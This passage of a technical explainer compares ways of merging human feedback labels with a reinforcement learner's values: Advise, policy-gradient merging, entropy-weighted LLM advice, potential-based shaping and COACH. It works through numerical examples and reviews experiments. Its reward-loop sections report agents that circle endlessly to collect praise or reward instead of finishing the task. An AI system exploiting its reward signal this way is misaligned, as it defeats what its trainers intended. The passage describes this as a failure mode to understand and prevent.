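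Once the agent has learned the Q-values accurately, more play leaves the gap at 5 and the odds at 28 to 1. The labels also stayed the same in this study, since the volunteers had recorded them before learning began. Bayesian Q-learning behaves differently because its distributions narrow with experience. Erskine and colleagues get a similar effect by dividing a base standard deviation by the square root of the number of visits. With the base variance of 5,000 that they used in a blood-glucose task, a gap of 5 would outweigh odds of 64 to 1 after about 1,900 visits to each move. A designer who keeps Boltzmann exploration can lower the temperature over time. At τ = 0.5, the same gap gives odds of about 22,000 to 1.

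Boltzmann exploration also brings back the exchange rate between feedback and reward that Advise was supposed to avoid. Under the single-optimum formula, a "good" has the same effect on the agent's choice as adding τ × log(C/(1−C)) to the Q-value. At C = 0.8 and τ = 1.5, a "good" is equivalent to about 2.1 points of reward, and three are equivalent to 6.2, which is more than the gap of 5. If the designer doubled every reward in the game, the gap would grow to 10 and the same three labels would no longer be enough to close it.

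The per-action formula that Cederborg and colleagues used is less vulnerable, especially to wrong "good" labels. Three wrong "good" labels on the worse move can at most double its weight relative to an unlabeled move, so at C = 0.8 the agent still picks the better move 93 percent of the time. With three wrong "bad" labels on the better move instead, the labels alone give odds of about 32 to 1 against it, and the agent picks it only 46 percent of the time. Three wrong "bad" labels on the better move and three wrong "good" labels on the worse one together restore the full odds of 64 to 1. At the study's value of C, 0.7, it takes five wrong "bad" labels on the better move to outweigh a gap of 5.

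Q-learning also overvalues actions that lead the agent to a state where wrong labels override its learned values. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two states. In the first, the agent can take 1 point at once or move to the second, where one action earns 10 points and the other loses 10. Wrong advice forces it to take the losing action there. Q-learning updates the first state using the best value available in the second, so the move keeps its value of 10 and the agent loses 10 points every time. Labels that override the reward 70 percent of the time cause a milder version of the same error, because the Q-values are calculated as if the agent will choose the best action in a state where it usually does not.

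### Learners that adjust the policy directly

A *policy-gradient* learner has no such table and adjusts its action probabilities directly. After an attempt, it raises the probability of each action it took in proportion to the reward that followed. Learning from actual outcomes in this way solves the two-state problem, since the loss of 10 counts against the move that led to it. But the method assumes that the agent samples its actions from its own policy, and an agent that samples from the merged policy breaks that assumption.

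The top middle cell shows how a wrong label can damage the learner's own policy. Suppose the learner chooses only between right, worth 10, and left, worth 8.1. It gives each move a score, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and starts at one half each. If it follows its own policy, its average update raises the score for right by 0.475, before multiplying by the learning rate. If a trainer with C = 0.9 then mistakenly labels left "good" once, the merged policy goes left nine times in ten. Left has the lower return, but the learner now updates on it nine times as often as on right. The average update therefore lowers the score for right by about 3.1, and the learner's own policy shifts toward the trainer's mistake. Plisnier and colleagues report that even PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used and more robust policy-gradient algorithm, diverged in their tests when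 outside directives overrode a small share of its actions.

Directed Policy Gradient fixes this by putting the multiplication inside the neural network. The network takes the state and the advice as inputs, computes the learner's own probabilities from the state, multiplies them by the advice, and rescales. The agent samples from this output, and the training procedure computes its update from the same output, so the sampled policy is also the trained policy. In the example, the average update for right becomes +0.17. Bad advice slows learning to about a third of its normal pace but no longer reverses it.

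Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) work out two special cases in *The Actor-Advisor*. With uniform advice, the update is exactly the ordinary policy-gradient update. With advice that allows only one action, the update is zero, so the agent's own preferences in that state neither drift nor improve while the advisor is in control. If the advice later stops, the agent has learned nothing about which action to choose there. For advice between these two extremes, the support for the method is experimental.

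In the 2018 experiments, an agent had to cross five rooms on a grid of 29 by 27 cells. A simulated person told it which door to take before it chose, whereas a label comes after the choice. An agent advised on 5 percent of its choices, about 1,000 pieces of advice in all, earned more than one that received human reward or punishment at the same rate, and it led from early in training. In a separate test, an agent that received 700 pieces of advice and then none ended up slightly ahead of one that received 10,000 punishments.

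The 2019 paper compares the merged update with simple overriding, in which the same advice replaces the robot's action and the update ignores the replacement. A simulated robot had to dock at a charging station on a table, while a backup policy turned it away from the edges and a rule of thumb helped it line up near the dock. The robot learned better with the merged update. The paper also uses a second learner as the advisor, a Q-learning network trained on the same task. That worked well in its tests, but the Bayesian argument for multiplying does not cover it, because both learners draw on the same experience and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

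### Averaging instead of multiplying

Other methods take a weighted average of the two policies, which treats agreement differently. If two independent sources each give the action "right" a probability of 0.8 against a single alternative, their average is 0.8. Their product is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, which is correct because each source multiplies the odds by 4. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg give the example of two people who each privately flip the same coin 20 times and see 5 and 15 heads. If both began with uniform priors, multiplying their distributions over the coin's bias gives the distribution either would have reached from all 40 flips, while averaging gives two peaks, one around each person's estimate.

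Averaging the two sources' probabilities has an advantage over multiplying them when one source is confidently wrong. If either source assigns an action zero probability, multiplying rules it out for good, whereas an equal average still gives it half the probability assigned by the other source.

In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), a person rates states from clearly harmful to clearly beneficial. The method turns each rating into a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty that sum to one, then fuses these opinions with the agent's policy using a formalism called subjective logic. For example, a belief of 0.2, a disbelief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3, with a starting probability of 0.25, give a probability of 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.275. Unlike Advise, which uses a single C for the trainer, this method lets one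 person be sure about some states and unsure about others.

A recent line of work takes advice from language models and weights it by *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero if one action gets everything and highest if all actions are equally likely. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, found that rewards kept rising during training with this weighting, and fell when the advisor's weight simply declined on a fixed schedule. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, built on that design. With H as the advisor's entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their policy is

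π(a) = (1 − H) × advisor(a) + H × agent(a)

The task is a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 50 steps. A planning program computed optimal solutions. The researchers trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on 21,500 samples from these solutions to predict the next action from a text description of the grid. At each step the model runs eight times, each time with a random tenth of its units switched off. The average of the eight outputs is the advice, and the entropy of that average determines how much weight the advice gets. The agent learns with PPO.

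On the four-by-four grid, this method reached the goal in 99.9 percent of 1,000 episodes, against 94 percent for a language-model advisor without the repeated runs. On the eight-by-eight grid, the figures were 99.7 and 72.3 percent. PPO without advice succeeded 5.9 percent of the time on the small grid and never on the large one. All these results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much performance varies between seeds.

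These results also reflect the advisor more than the agent's learning. The method failed only once in 1,000 episodes on the small grid, and the PPO agent updated only once every 50 episodes, so the method must have succeeded in at least 49 of the first 50, before the agent had learned anything. When the advisor handed control to the agent on a fixed schedule, success dropped to 74.9 percent on the small grid and 0.1 percent on the large one. The published algorithm also trains the PPO agent on actions sampled from the blend, a practice Plisnier and colleagues warned about.

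The weight depends only on the advisor's entropy, not on the agent's own confidence. Suppose there are four moves and the advisor wrongly puts 0.97 on one of them and 0.01 on each of the others. Its entropy is about 12 percent of the maximum, so the agent's policy gets a weight of 0.12. Even if long experience has made the agent 99.9 percent sure of a different move, it picks that move only 13 percent of the time under the blend, compared with about 91 percent under the product rule.

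This experiment hardly tests that weakness, because the advisor was a model trained on a planner's solutions and matched the planner's choice on 99.17 percent of states. The results therefore do not show how well entropy weighting would work with a human trainer who is wrong one time in five.

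## Why labels do not create reward loops, and what can still go wrong

When a designer turns praise into reward, an agent can earn more by repeating a loop of actions than by finishing the task. This can happen even in a task with two states and a trainer who never makes a mistake.

State A leads to state B, and B leads to the goal, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the attempt. The agent can also step back from B to A or stand still in A. The trainer presses "good" after every move toward the goal and gives no other feedback. Each "good" counts as +1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

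The move from A to B earns 1. The move from B to the goal earns 3 + 1 = 4, which counts as 3.6 one step later, so finishing is worth 4.6 from A. An agent that steps back to A every time earns 1 on every second move, forever:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

From B, stepping back is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, while finishing is worth 4. An agent that maximizes reward therefore never reaches the goal, even though the trainer praised only correct moves.

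Small changes to the numbers remove the loop. It disappears if a "good" is worth less than about 0.8, if the discount factor is below about 0.88, or if the trainer presses "bad" at every step back and each press counts as −0.14 or lower.

Suppose the agent reads the same presses as labels, with C = 0.8 and the single-optimum formula. After ten loops, the odds in favor of moving from A to B are about a million to one, but those ten labels leave finishing and stepping back equally likely in B. The first time the agent finishes, the trainer praises that move too, and the odds of finishing over stepping back become 4 to 1. Stepping back never gains from the praise that follows in A, because Advise does not add up labels along a path.

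Adding up praise is harmless in some tasks. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers a task that never ends, in which the trainer gives 1 for every action that matches the intended policy and 0 for every other action. The intended policy then earns 1 + γ + γ² + ..., and any mistake removes a term, so an agent that maximizes the sum learns what the trainer wants. In the two-state example, however, reaching the goal ends both the attempt and the praise. An agent that circles is praised only half the time, but it can collect more praise in total because it never stops.

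### When added reward is safe

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of added reward that cannot change which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the agent for the change in potential on each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole path, the discounted added rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every potential between the start and the goal is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the goal has potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every course of action from that state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policy in every possible task.

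In the two-state example, the formula gives +1 for both forward moves only if Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(A) = −1.9. Stepping back from B then earns a reward of −0.71, and standing still in A earns 0.19. Starting from A, circling is worth 1.9 and finishing is worth 4.6. The difference of 2.7 is the same as it would be without a trainer.

Few people would give a penalty of 0.71 for a step back and a reward of 0.19 for standing still. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) note in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that a person may find it difficult or impossible to express advice as a potential. Griffith and colleagues add that human feedback breaks the condition because it is infrequent and sometimes wrong. Missing one "bad" is enough to break it, since the rewards and penalties no longer cancel. Feedback that breaks the condition can still be harmless in a particular task,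 as the −0.14 above shows, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed that a program could learn a potential from whatever advice a person gives. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. On a two-by-two grid, with an advisor who rewarded moves away from the goal, the agent did not settle on the best route. A corrected version did, but it learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good. Behboudian's group proposed an alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, which leaves the task reward unchanged. It keeps the advice in a separate table and gives it a weight in the choice of action that falls to zero during training. The method passed both tests, but the researchers tuned how fast the weight fell, and the best rate was ten times slower for good advice than for bad. A designer who does not know how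 good the advice is cannot choose that rate in advance.

### Loops in experiments

Reward loops are common in practice. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

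The designers wrote the reward in that case, but ordinary people also give feedback that contains loops. Ho and colleagues added up the feedback that participants gave a dog along one circuit, which followed the path toward the house and then cut back through the garden to the start. On a scale from −1 to +1 per move, the circuit earned +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Afterwards, 92 percent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing at all. So most of them gave feedback they should have expected a praise-seeking dog to exploit, which suggests that they were not thinking of praise as something the dog would try to collect. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days, and 24 of them still gave it more reward than punishment when it walked the circuit on the last day. The researchers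 had scripted the dogs' moves, so no participant saw a dog learn to exploit the praise and had the chance to stop it.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, measured how much reward loops damage learning. They used records from 19 people who had trained an agent on the mountain car task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. For each person they built a model that predicted that person's feedback, then trained new agents with those predictions as the only reward. With no discounting, the agents trained on all 19 models ended up failing to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible score. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more predicted praise and did worse at the task. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted agents, and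 all five were moving in some kind of circuit.

Knox and Stone attribute reward loops to generous praise. In their records from two tasks, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total. Without discounting, repeating any loop with a positive total forever yields infinite reward, which exceeds any finite reward at the goal. However, these trainers were teaching an agent that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have praised differently if they had seen it start to loop. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) later turned tasks that end at a goal into tasks that continue past it. This reduced the problem and in some cases removed it, as the argument by Shah and colleagues would suggest. The problem returned, even in continuing tasks, when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current position.

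In Griffith and colleagues' reward-shaping baseline, loops appeared when feedback was rare or sometimes wrong. In Frogger, these loops limited the value of a "right" to 1. The researchers tried only powers of ten, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 1 and 10. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two adjacent cells until the ghost came close and drove it away, so they could use a larger value.

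Rare feedback was dangerous partly because of how the baseline stored it. The baseline kept a running record of the feedback for each action and gave the agent that amount of reward again whenever it repeated the action, whether or not the trainer responded. One early "right" could therefore keep rewarding the agent for a while, even if the trainer never pressed "wrong" for the move that led back.

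### Going in circles without a reward

Wrong labels can still keep an agent moving back and forth. Suppose that in B the trainer has mistakenly praised stepping back three times and has never labeled finishing. At C = 0.8, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of stepping back. An agent that follows only the labels and always moves from A to B takes about 130 moves on average to reach the goal.

This agent gains nothing by going back and forth, and more information ends the problem. If the trainer keeps labeling, four out of five new labels on stepping back will be "bad", so the mistaken lead of three will disappear after about five more labels on average. The agent's own experience also helps, because finishing is worth 3 from B and stepping back is worth 2.43. As its Q-value estimates become more precise, the product rule shifts toward finishing. In a reward loop, by contrast, further praise for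 the correct move from A to B only increases the reward for looping.

Random mistakes seldom produce such a lead, since three wrong labels in a row have a probability of 0.008, but a trainer with a different idea of what to praise can easily produce one. For example, the participants in Ho and colleagues' first experiment who judged the tile instead of the move would praise both moves in B, so the label count would reflect how often the agent made each move, not how good the move is. If the agent happens to step back first, the praise makes it four times as likely to step back as to finish on its next visit, and repeated praise raises this to 16 times, then 64 times. If it follows only the labels, it has a 74 percent chance of never trying the other move. It can't correct this from its own experience, because it has not yet seen the goal.

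The per-action formula is safer with such a trainer because it limits how far praise alone can raise a move above an unlabeled one, so the agent finishes within about three visits on average.

### When the trainer's standard changes

In the example of the rat that learns to pull a chain, ten old "good" labels for touching it outweighed three new ones for pulling it by 16,384 to 1. Griffith and colleagues expected the agent's own learning to take over once the shaping stopped. But Advise does not treat silence as feedback, so the old labels still count in full, and the agent would pull more often than touch only if its own experience favored pulling by more than 16,384 to 1. If the trainer pressed "bad" each time the rat touched the chain, seven presses would make the two moves equally likely.

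One remedy is to let old labels fade. Knox and Stone gave recent feedback more weight because they believed a trainer's standard changes during a session. Suppose each new label in a state first multiplies all the older counts there by 0.8. The ten labels for touching then add up to about 4.5. After three labels for pulling, the count for touching has shrunk to 2.3 and the count for pulling is 2.4. But no count can exceed 5. With a trainer at C = 0.55, a lead of 5 gives odds of only 2.7 to 1, so the agent won't become confident however many labels it gets. Fading therefore helps when a reliable trainer's standard changes, but hurts when the trainer is unreliable and the standard stays the same.

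MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) raise a more general objection in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They argue that Advise and similar methods assume that feedback on an action does not depend on how the learner currently behaves, and they tested this assumption with online participants. Each participant trained a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. The dog behaved badly, passably or well in the first two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green tiles but was not the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, average feedback for the first step of that route was 9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched a passable one, and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one.

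The sign of the feedback changed even though the state and the action were identical. Responses varied widely within each group (the standard deviation after a bad dog was 22.2), so not everyone graded this way. Still, the averages show that some people judge a move by whether it improves on the learner's earlier behavior.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the expected value of following the agent's current policy. In the top middle cell of the three-by-three grid, bumping the wall is worth 9. While the agent usually goes left, for 8.1, the bump is an improvement of 0.9, so the trainer labels it "good". Once the agent usually goes right, for 10, the same bump is 1 worse, so the trainer labels it "bad". No single value of C describes this trainer's labels on bumping the wall, because whether they are correct about the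 optimal action depends on when the trainer gives them.

Praise also tends to taper off. In the eight-day experiment by Ho and colleagues, reward for correct steps fell from day three onward. If a trainer praises the bump five times early on, then praises moving right three times and stops, Advise favors the bump by 16 to 1. Two "bad" labels on the bump make the two actions equally likely, so a trainer who is still watching can correct the mistake quickly. If the trainer has left, only the agent's own experience can correct it.

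MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, changes the policy directly, by an amount proportional to each signal. If the signals measure advantage, COACH cannot be drawn into a reward loop, because an agent that follows its current policy averages zero advantage at every step and therefore has no net reward to collect. But Shah and colleagues show that the original COACH ignores the discount factor and can settle on a poor policy when the trainer signals one-step rewards or correct actions instead. Their variant adds the discount and converges, though possibly only to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve.

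Using COACH, a trainer taught a wheeled robot five behaviors, each in under two minutes. Under TAMER, the robot kept forgetting earlier lessons and failed to learn the two behaviors that built on simpler skills. The trainer, who co-wrote the COACH paper, deliberately used techniques that suit COACH. The comparison did not include Advise, so it does not measure how much this kind of feedback would harm an agent that counts labels.

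## Sparse, wrong and late labels in simulated tests

In 2013, Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that turn feedback into numbers, using an oracle in place of a human trainer. With an oracle, the experimenter can set precise values for the consistency C and the *feedback likelihood* L, the probability that the trainer comments on an action. An oracle with L = 0.1 and C = 1 comments on one action in ten and is always right. If L = 1 and C = 0.55, it comments on every action but is only slightly more accurate than chance.

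### The games and the rival methods

One game was Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent gains 10 points for each pellet and another 500 for eating both, and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. The other game was Frogger on a four-by-four grid. The frog gains 500 points for crossing a road and loses 500 if it jumps into one of two water hazards or a car hits it. A person built the oracle by marking the optimal action in every state by hand. Each agent played 300 games per run, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 runs.

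All the agents learned from the task reward with Bayesian Q-learning. The rival methods also kept two numbers, H and B, for each action in each state. H recorded the feedback, counting "right" as a reward of r and "wrong" as −r, and B set how much influence that feedback had. Each label on an action raised its B by 1, and every time step without one lowered it by 0.001, so the influence of a single label lasted 1,000 steps.

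Action Biasing adds B × H to each action's estimated Q-value when the agent chooses an action. Under Control Sharing, there is a probability B (capped at 1) that the agent takes the action with the highest H, and otherwise it makes its own choice. Reward Shaping adds B × H to the task reward.

The influence term B matters a great deal. For Action Biasing, Griffith and colleagues set r to 100. Suppose the trainer wrongly praises a move whose Q-value is 5 below the best, then never comments on it again. The bonus is 100 × B, so the agent keeps preferring the worse move until B drops below 0.05, about 950 steps later.

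The fading influence resembles a design that Knox and Stone described in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012). To let a trainer step in at any point during learning, they made the trainer's influence grow in situations where the trainer had recently given feedback and shrink elsewhere. Their agent predicted feedback with a model that generalized to similar states. The 2013 versions used a table, so each label affected only the state where it was given.

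Griffith and colleagues tuned the competing methods by hand with a perfect trainer and kept those settings for imperfect trainers. Advise received the true value of C each time.

### Results with four kinds of trainer

The scores below are total reward over the 300 games, scaled so that 0 matches an agent without a trainer and 1 is the maximum possible. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation.

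| Trainer | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, always right (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.02 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| Constant, nearly random (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 ± 0.11 | −0.33 ± 0.17 | −2.87 ± 0.12 | −0.47 ± 0.30 |
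| | Frogger | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.08 |
| Rare, always right (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.07 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | −0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.12 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |

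The original table has contradictory headings for the two middle settings. The columns named "Reduced Consistency" list L = 0.1 and C = 1, and those named "Reduced Frequency" list L = 1 and C = 0.55. The rows above follow the names, because Griffith and colleagues discuss the −2.87 as a case of reduced consistency, and an agent following labels that are always right could hardly do so badly.

Advise had the highest mean in six of the eight cases and Action Biasing in the other two. Action Biasing's lead was too small to be conclusive in Frogger with a nearly random trainer, but it was clear in Pac-Man with the moderate trainer, at 0.25 against 0.13. Griffith and colleagues suggest that Action Biasing's overly strong feedback gave the agent an extra push toward the goal, and that labels came often enough to keep this from doing harm.

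Control Sharing did badly with the nearly random trainer because a single label raises B to 1 or more. The agent then takes the action the labels favor almost every time and ignores what it has learned on its own. Lowering B would help, but at each step the agent would still follow either the labels or its own learning, never a combination of the two. Advise gave each of these labels a weight of only 0.20 in log-odds, so they did not help it and did almost no harm.

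### A larger game

Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars and kept all the parameters fixed. They could no longer mark the best moves by hand, so they ran Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 games each and treated the highest-valued action as the best move in each of the 33,360 states encountered. The oracle labeled half of the actions and was right 80 percent of the time. Advise outperformed the agent without a trainer throughout the 50,000 games, with about the same benefit as in the small game. The three competing methods had a negligible effect.

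The fading influence explains the difference, since Advise's labels do not expire. An agent that visited all 33,360 states equally often would return to a given state about once every 33,360 steps, and by then a label's influence would have been zero for more than 32,000 steps. Real visits are less even, but many labels must have expired before the agent could use them. A designer could fix this by raising b, the amount each label adds, or by slowing the decay, but would have to find new values for every game.

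### When the estimate of C is wrong

Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong estimate of C by keeping the moderate trainer, whose true C was 0.8, and giving Advise an estimate of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. With 0.55, the agent learned about as fast as it did without a trainer, because each label then gets about a seventh of its correct weight. With 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value.

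Under the single-optimum formula, an estimate of C = 1.0 gives all the probability to whichever action has the largest label difference. That works well when labels are frequent, because new ones soon correct a mistake. When labels are rare, the agent can keep repeating a bad move for a long time. If the only label in a state so far is a mistaken "good", the agent repeats that move on every visit, regardless of its own experience, until later labels cancel the mistaken one. With a trainer whose C is 0.8, this takes about 1.7 more labels on average, or about three visits at L = 0.5 and about 170 at L = 0.01.

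Griffith and colleagues recommend using the closest overestimate of the true value of C, a wording proposed by one of their reviewers. A short version of the paper recommends a value as close to the truth as possible. That advice is safer, because the experiment tested only one trainer, who was right 80 percent of the time and labeled half of all actions, and it included no case where the designer thought a nearly random trainer was reliable. Yamagata and colleagues found severe losses with a fixed estimate of 0.8 for trainers who labeled only a fifth of the actions, some of whom were wrong more often than right. Later algorithms estimate C during learning, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

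### What the oracle left out

The oracle made mistakes at random, with the same probability in every state, as Advise assumes. The −10 penalty on extra optimal actions also made the games fit the single-optimum formula. The experiments therefore show that Advise uses labels efficiently when its model of the trainer is correct, but they cannot show how well that model describes people.

The comparison also favored Advise because it knew C in every setting, while the rivals kept parameters chosen for a perfect trainer. Griffith and colleagues argue correctly that knowing C would not have shown how to set the rivals' parameters, but retuning them for each trainer would have narrowed the gap. With r set to zero, its best value, Action Biasing would have scored 0 with the nearly random trainer in Pac-Man, about the same as Advise's −0.01. Advise's advantage in that case is that nobody has to search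 for the right r.

One reviewer called the games too easy, and another wanted to see feedback likelihoods (L) below 1 percent. The lowest L in the experiments was 10 percent, which still demands a lot of a person's attention. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) used the same small Pac-Man with human trainers and set L to 1 percent to reduce that demand. One run still took 1.5 hours on average, and a run on a medium-sized map takes about 11 times as long. At those speeds, simulated trainers are the only practical way to test hundreds of runs.

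A third reviewer doubted that the gains justified so much feedback, since an agent given the oracle's knowledge as demonstrations could start from a very good policy. Griffith and colleagues replied that people sometimes find it easier to criticize than to demonstrate a whole task perfectly, and that they don't know what to do in every situation. Both points are reasonable, but experiments with an oracle that knows the best action in every state can't test them. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes the same criticism of simulated trainers, although Cederborg and colleagues had by then tested policy shaping with human volunteers.

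*Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) removed one of the limits, the small table of states, by training a simulated two-jointed robot arm to reach a target. The paper averages results over 100 random parameter settings because designers who rely on human feedback can rarely tune parameters. When all labels were correct, its neural-network version of Advise collected 16 percent more reward than an agent without a trainer. It collected 4 percent more when 75 percent of labels were correct and about 2 percent less when 60 percent were correct, but neither of these two differences was statistically significant. At 60 percent, a competing method that adds predicted feedback to the Q-values did significantly worse than the agent without a trainer, by 6 percent. The errors were again random and the agent again knew C, so the study supports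 the 2013 result but doesn't test its main assumption.

### Advice given before the action

A trainer can also give advice before the agent acts. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, simulated a robot that wipes a table and must move a cup out of the way. The task has 53 states and seven actions, and a mistake such as reaching for the cup while holding the sponge ends the attempt with a reward of −1. The trainer, another program that had already learned the task, told the learner what to do next on some steps. Cruz and colleagues call this policy shaping, but in Najar and Chetouani's terms it is decision biasing, because the learner does not store the advice.

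They varied L, C and *obedience*, the probability that the learner follows the advice it receives. With advice on a quarter of the steps, consistency mattered most. At C = 0.75, learners did no better than they did alone. At C = 1, they did much better, even when they obeyed only a quarter of the time. As C rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the benefit grew from none to nearly that of perfect advice. More frequent advice brought little improvement, and at C = 0.75 it slightly lowered the reward. When the advice was poor, learners did better if they followed it less often.

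This sensitivity comes partly from the task and partly from the learner. Suppose an attempt takes 20 moves and an obedient learner has a one-in-four chance of receiving advice on each move. At C = 0.8, it follows at least one piece of wrong advice in 64 percent of attempts, and at C = 0.95 in 22 percent. An Advise agent would collect several labels in the same state before relying on them heavily. The study is therefore stronger evidence against obeying single pieces of advice than against methods that pool them.

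Cruz and colleagues also found that the program with the highest reward was a worse teacher than one that earned far less. The first had mostly practiced the shorter of two routes and had learned little about what to do elsewhere. The second had practiced both routes about equally, and its learners improved faster and earned more. A trainer like the first has a high C on its own route and a low C off it, so a single value for the whole task would be wrong in both places.

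### Labels that arrive late

In the 2013 simulations, the oracle's label always referred to the agent's last action. A person takes time to react, and a fast agent may act again before the label arrives. Advise credits each label to the last action, so a late "good" raises the label difference of an action the person wasn't judging. Griffith and colleagues left this problem to future work. One of their reviewers suspected that delay causes much of the inconsistency in human feedback, and thought this might favor Advise, which allows for inconsistent labels.

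That is true only if delay produces the kind of errors Advise assumes. In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues simulated trainers whose labels arrived on time 30 percent of the time, one step late 60 percent of the time, and two steps late 10 percent of the time. Suppose the trainer never misjudges a move, and each of the agent's moves independently has a 50 percent chance of being good. A late label is then right about the move it lands on half the time, so 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent of labels are right. Advise can handle this with C = 0.65, though it needs about 17 labels where one on-time label would be enough.

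The errors change once the agent improves. If it makes good moves 90 percent of the time, most late labels are "good". Labels are then right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93 percent of the time on a good move, but only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37 percent of the time on a mistake. The mistake therefore gets more "good" labels than "bad" ones, and the per-action formula eventually rates it as probably optimal. The single-optimum formula still favors the good move, because its surplus of "good" labels grows faster. But no single value of C fits the labels on both good moves and mistakes, even though the trainer never misjudged a move.

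One remedy is to spread each label over several recent actions. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that a label refers to one action but that the agent cannot tell which. They choose a probability density f for the trainer's delay and give each action a share of the credit:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the action ended to the time since it began

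The shares add up to one. Knox and Stone set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, since people can't respond faster than that. They think a trainer can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second.

In a mountain car task where the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, the researchers assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a label arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. Advise would have given the whole label to the action that had just ended, which the trainer could not have been judging with those delays.

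Griffith and colleagues name this approach as a good starting point for Advise. The simplest version would add fractions to the label difference, for instance 0.375 for a "good" with that share of the credit. A more exact version lowers the consistency of the label. If an action has a share c, and a label meant for another action is as likely to be right as wrong about this one, the label is correct about it with probability

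c × C + (1 − c) × ½ = ½ + c (C − ½)

At C = 0.8 and c = 0.375, this is 0.61, which multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by 1.58. Adding 0.375 to the label difference multiplies them by 1.68, so this shortcut is slightly overconfident. Both versions assume that errors in late labels are random, an assumption that fails once the agent makes good moves most of the time.

Arakawa and colleagues tested delay in an eight-by-eight maze. Their simulated trainer gave +1 for a move that reduced the distance to the goal and −1 for any other. Adding this feedback to the reward helped an agent when labels came on time, but the gain disappeared with the delays above. Their method, DQN-TAMER, kept learning faster than the others. It trains one network on the task reward and another on the feedback, adds the two to choose an action, and reduces the weight of the feedback over time. DQN-TAMER wrongly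 assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely.

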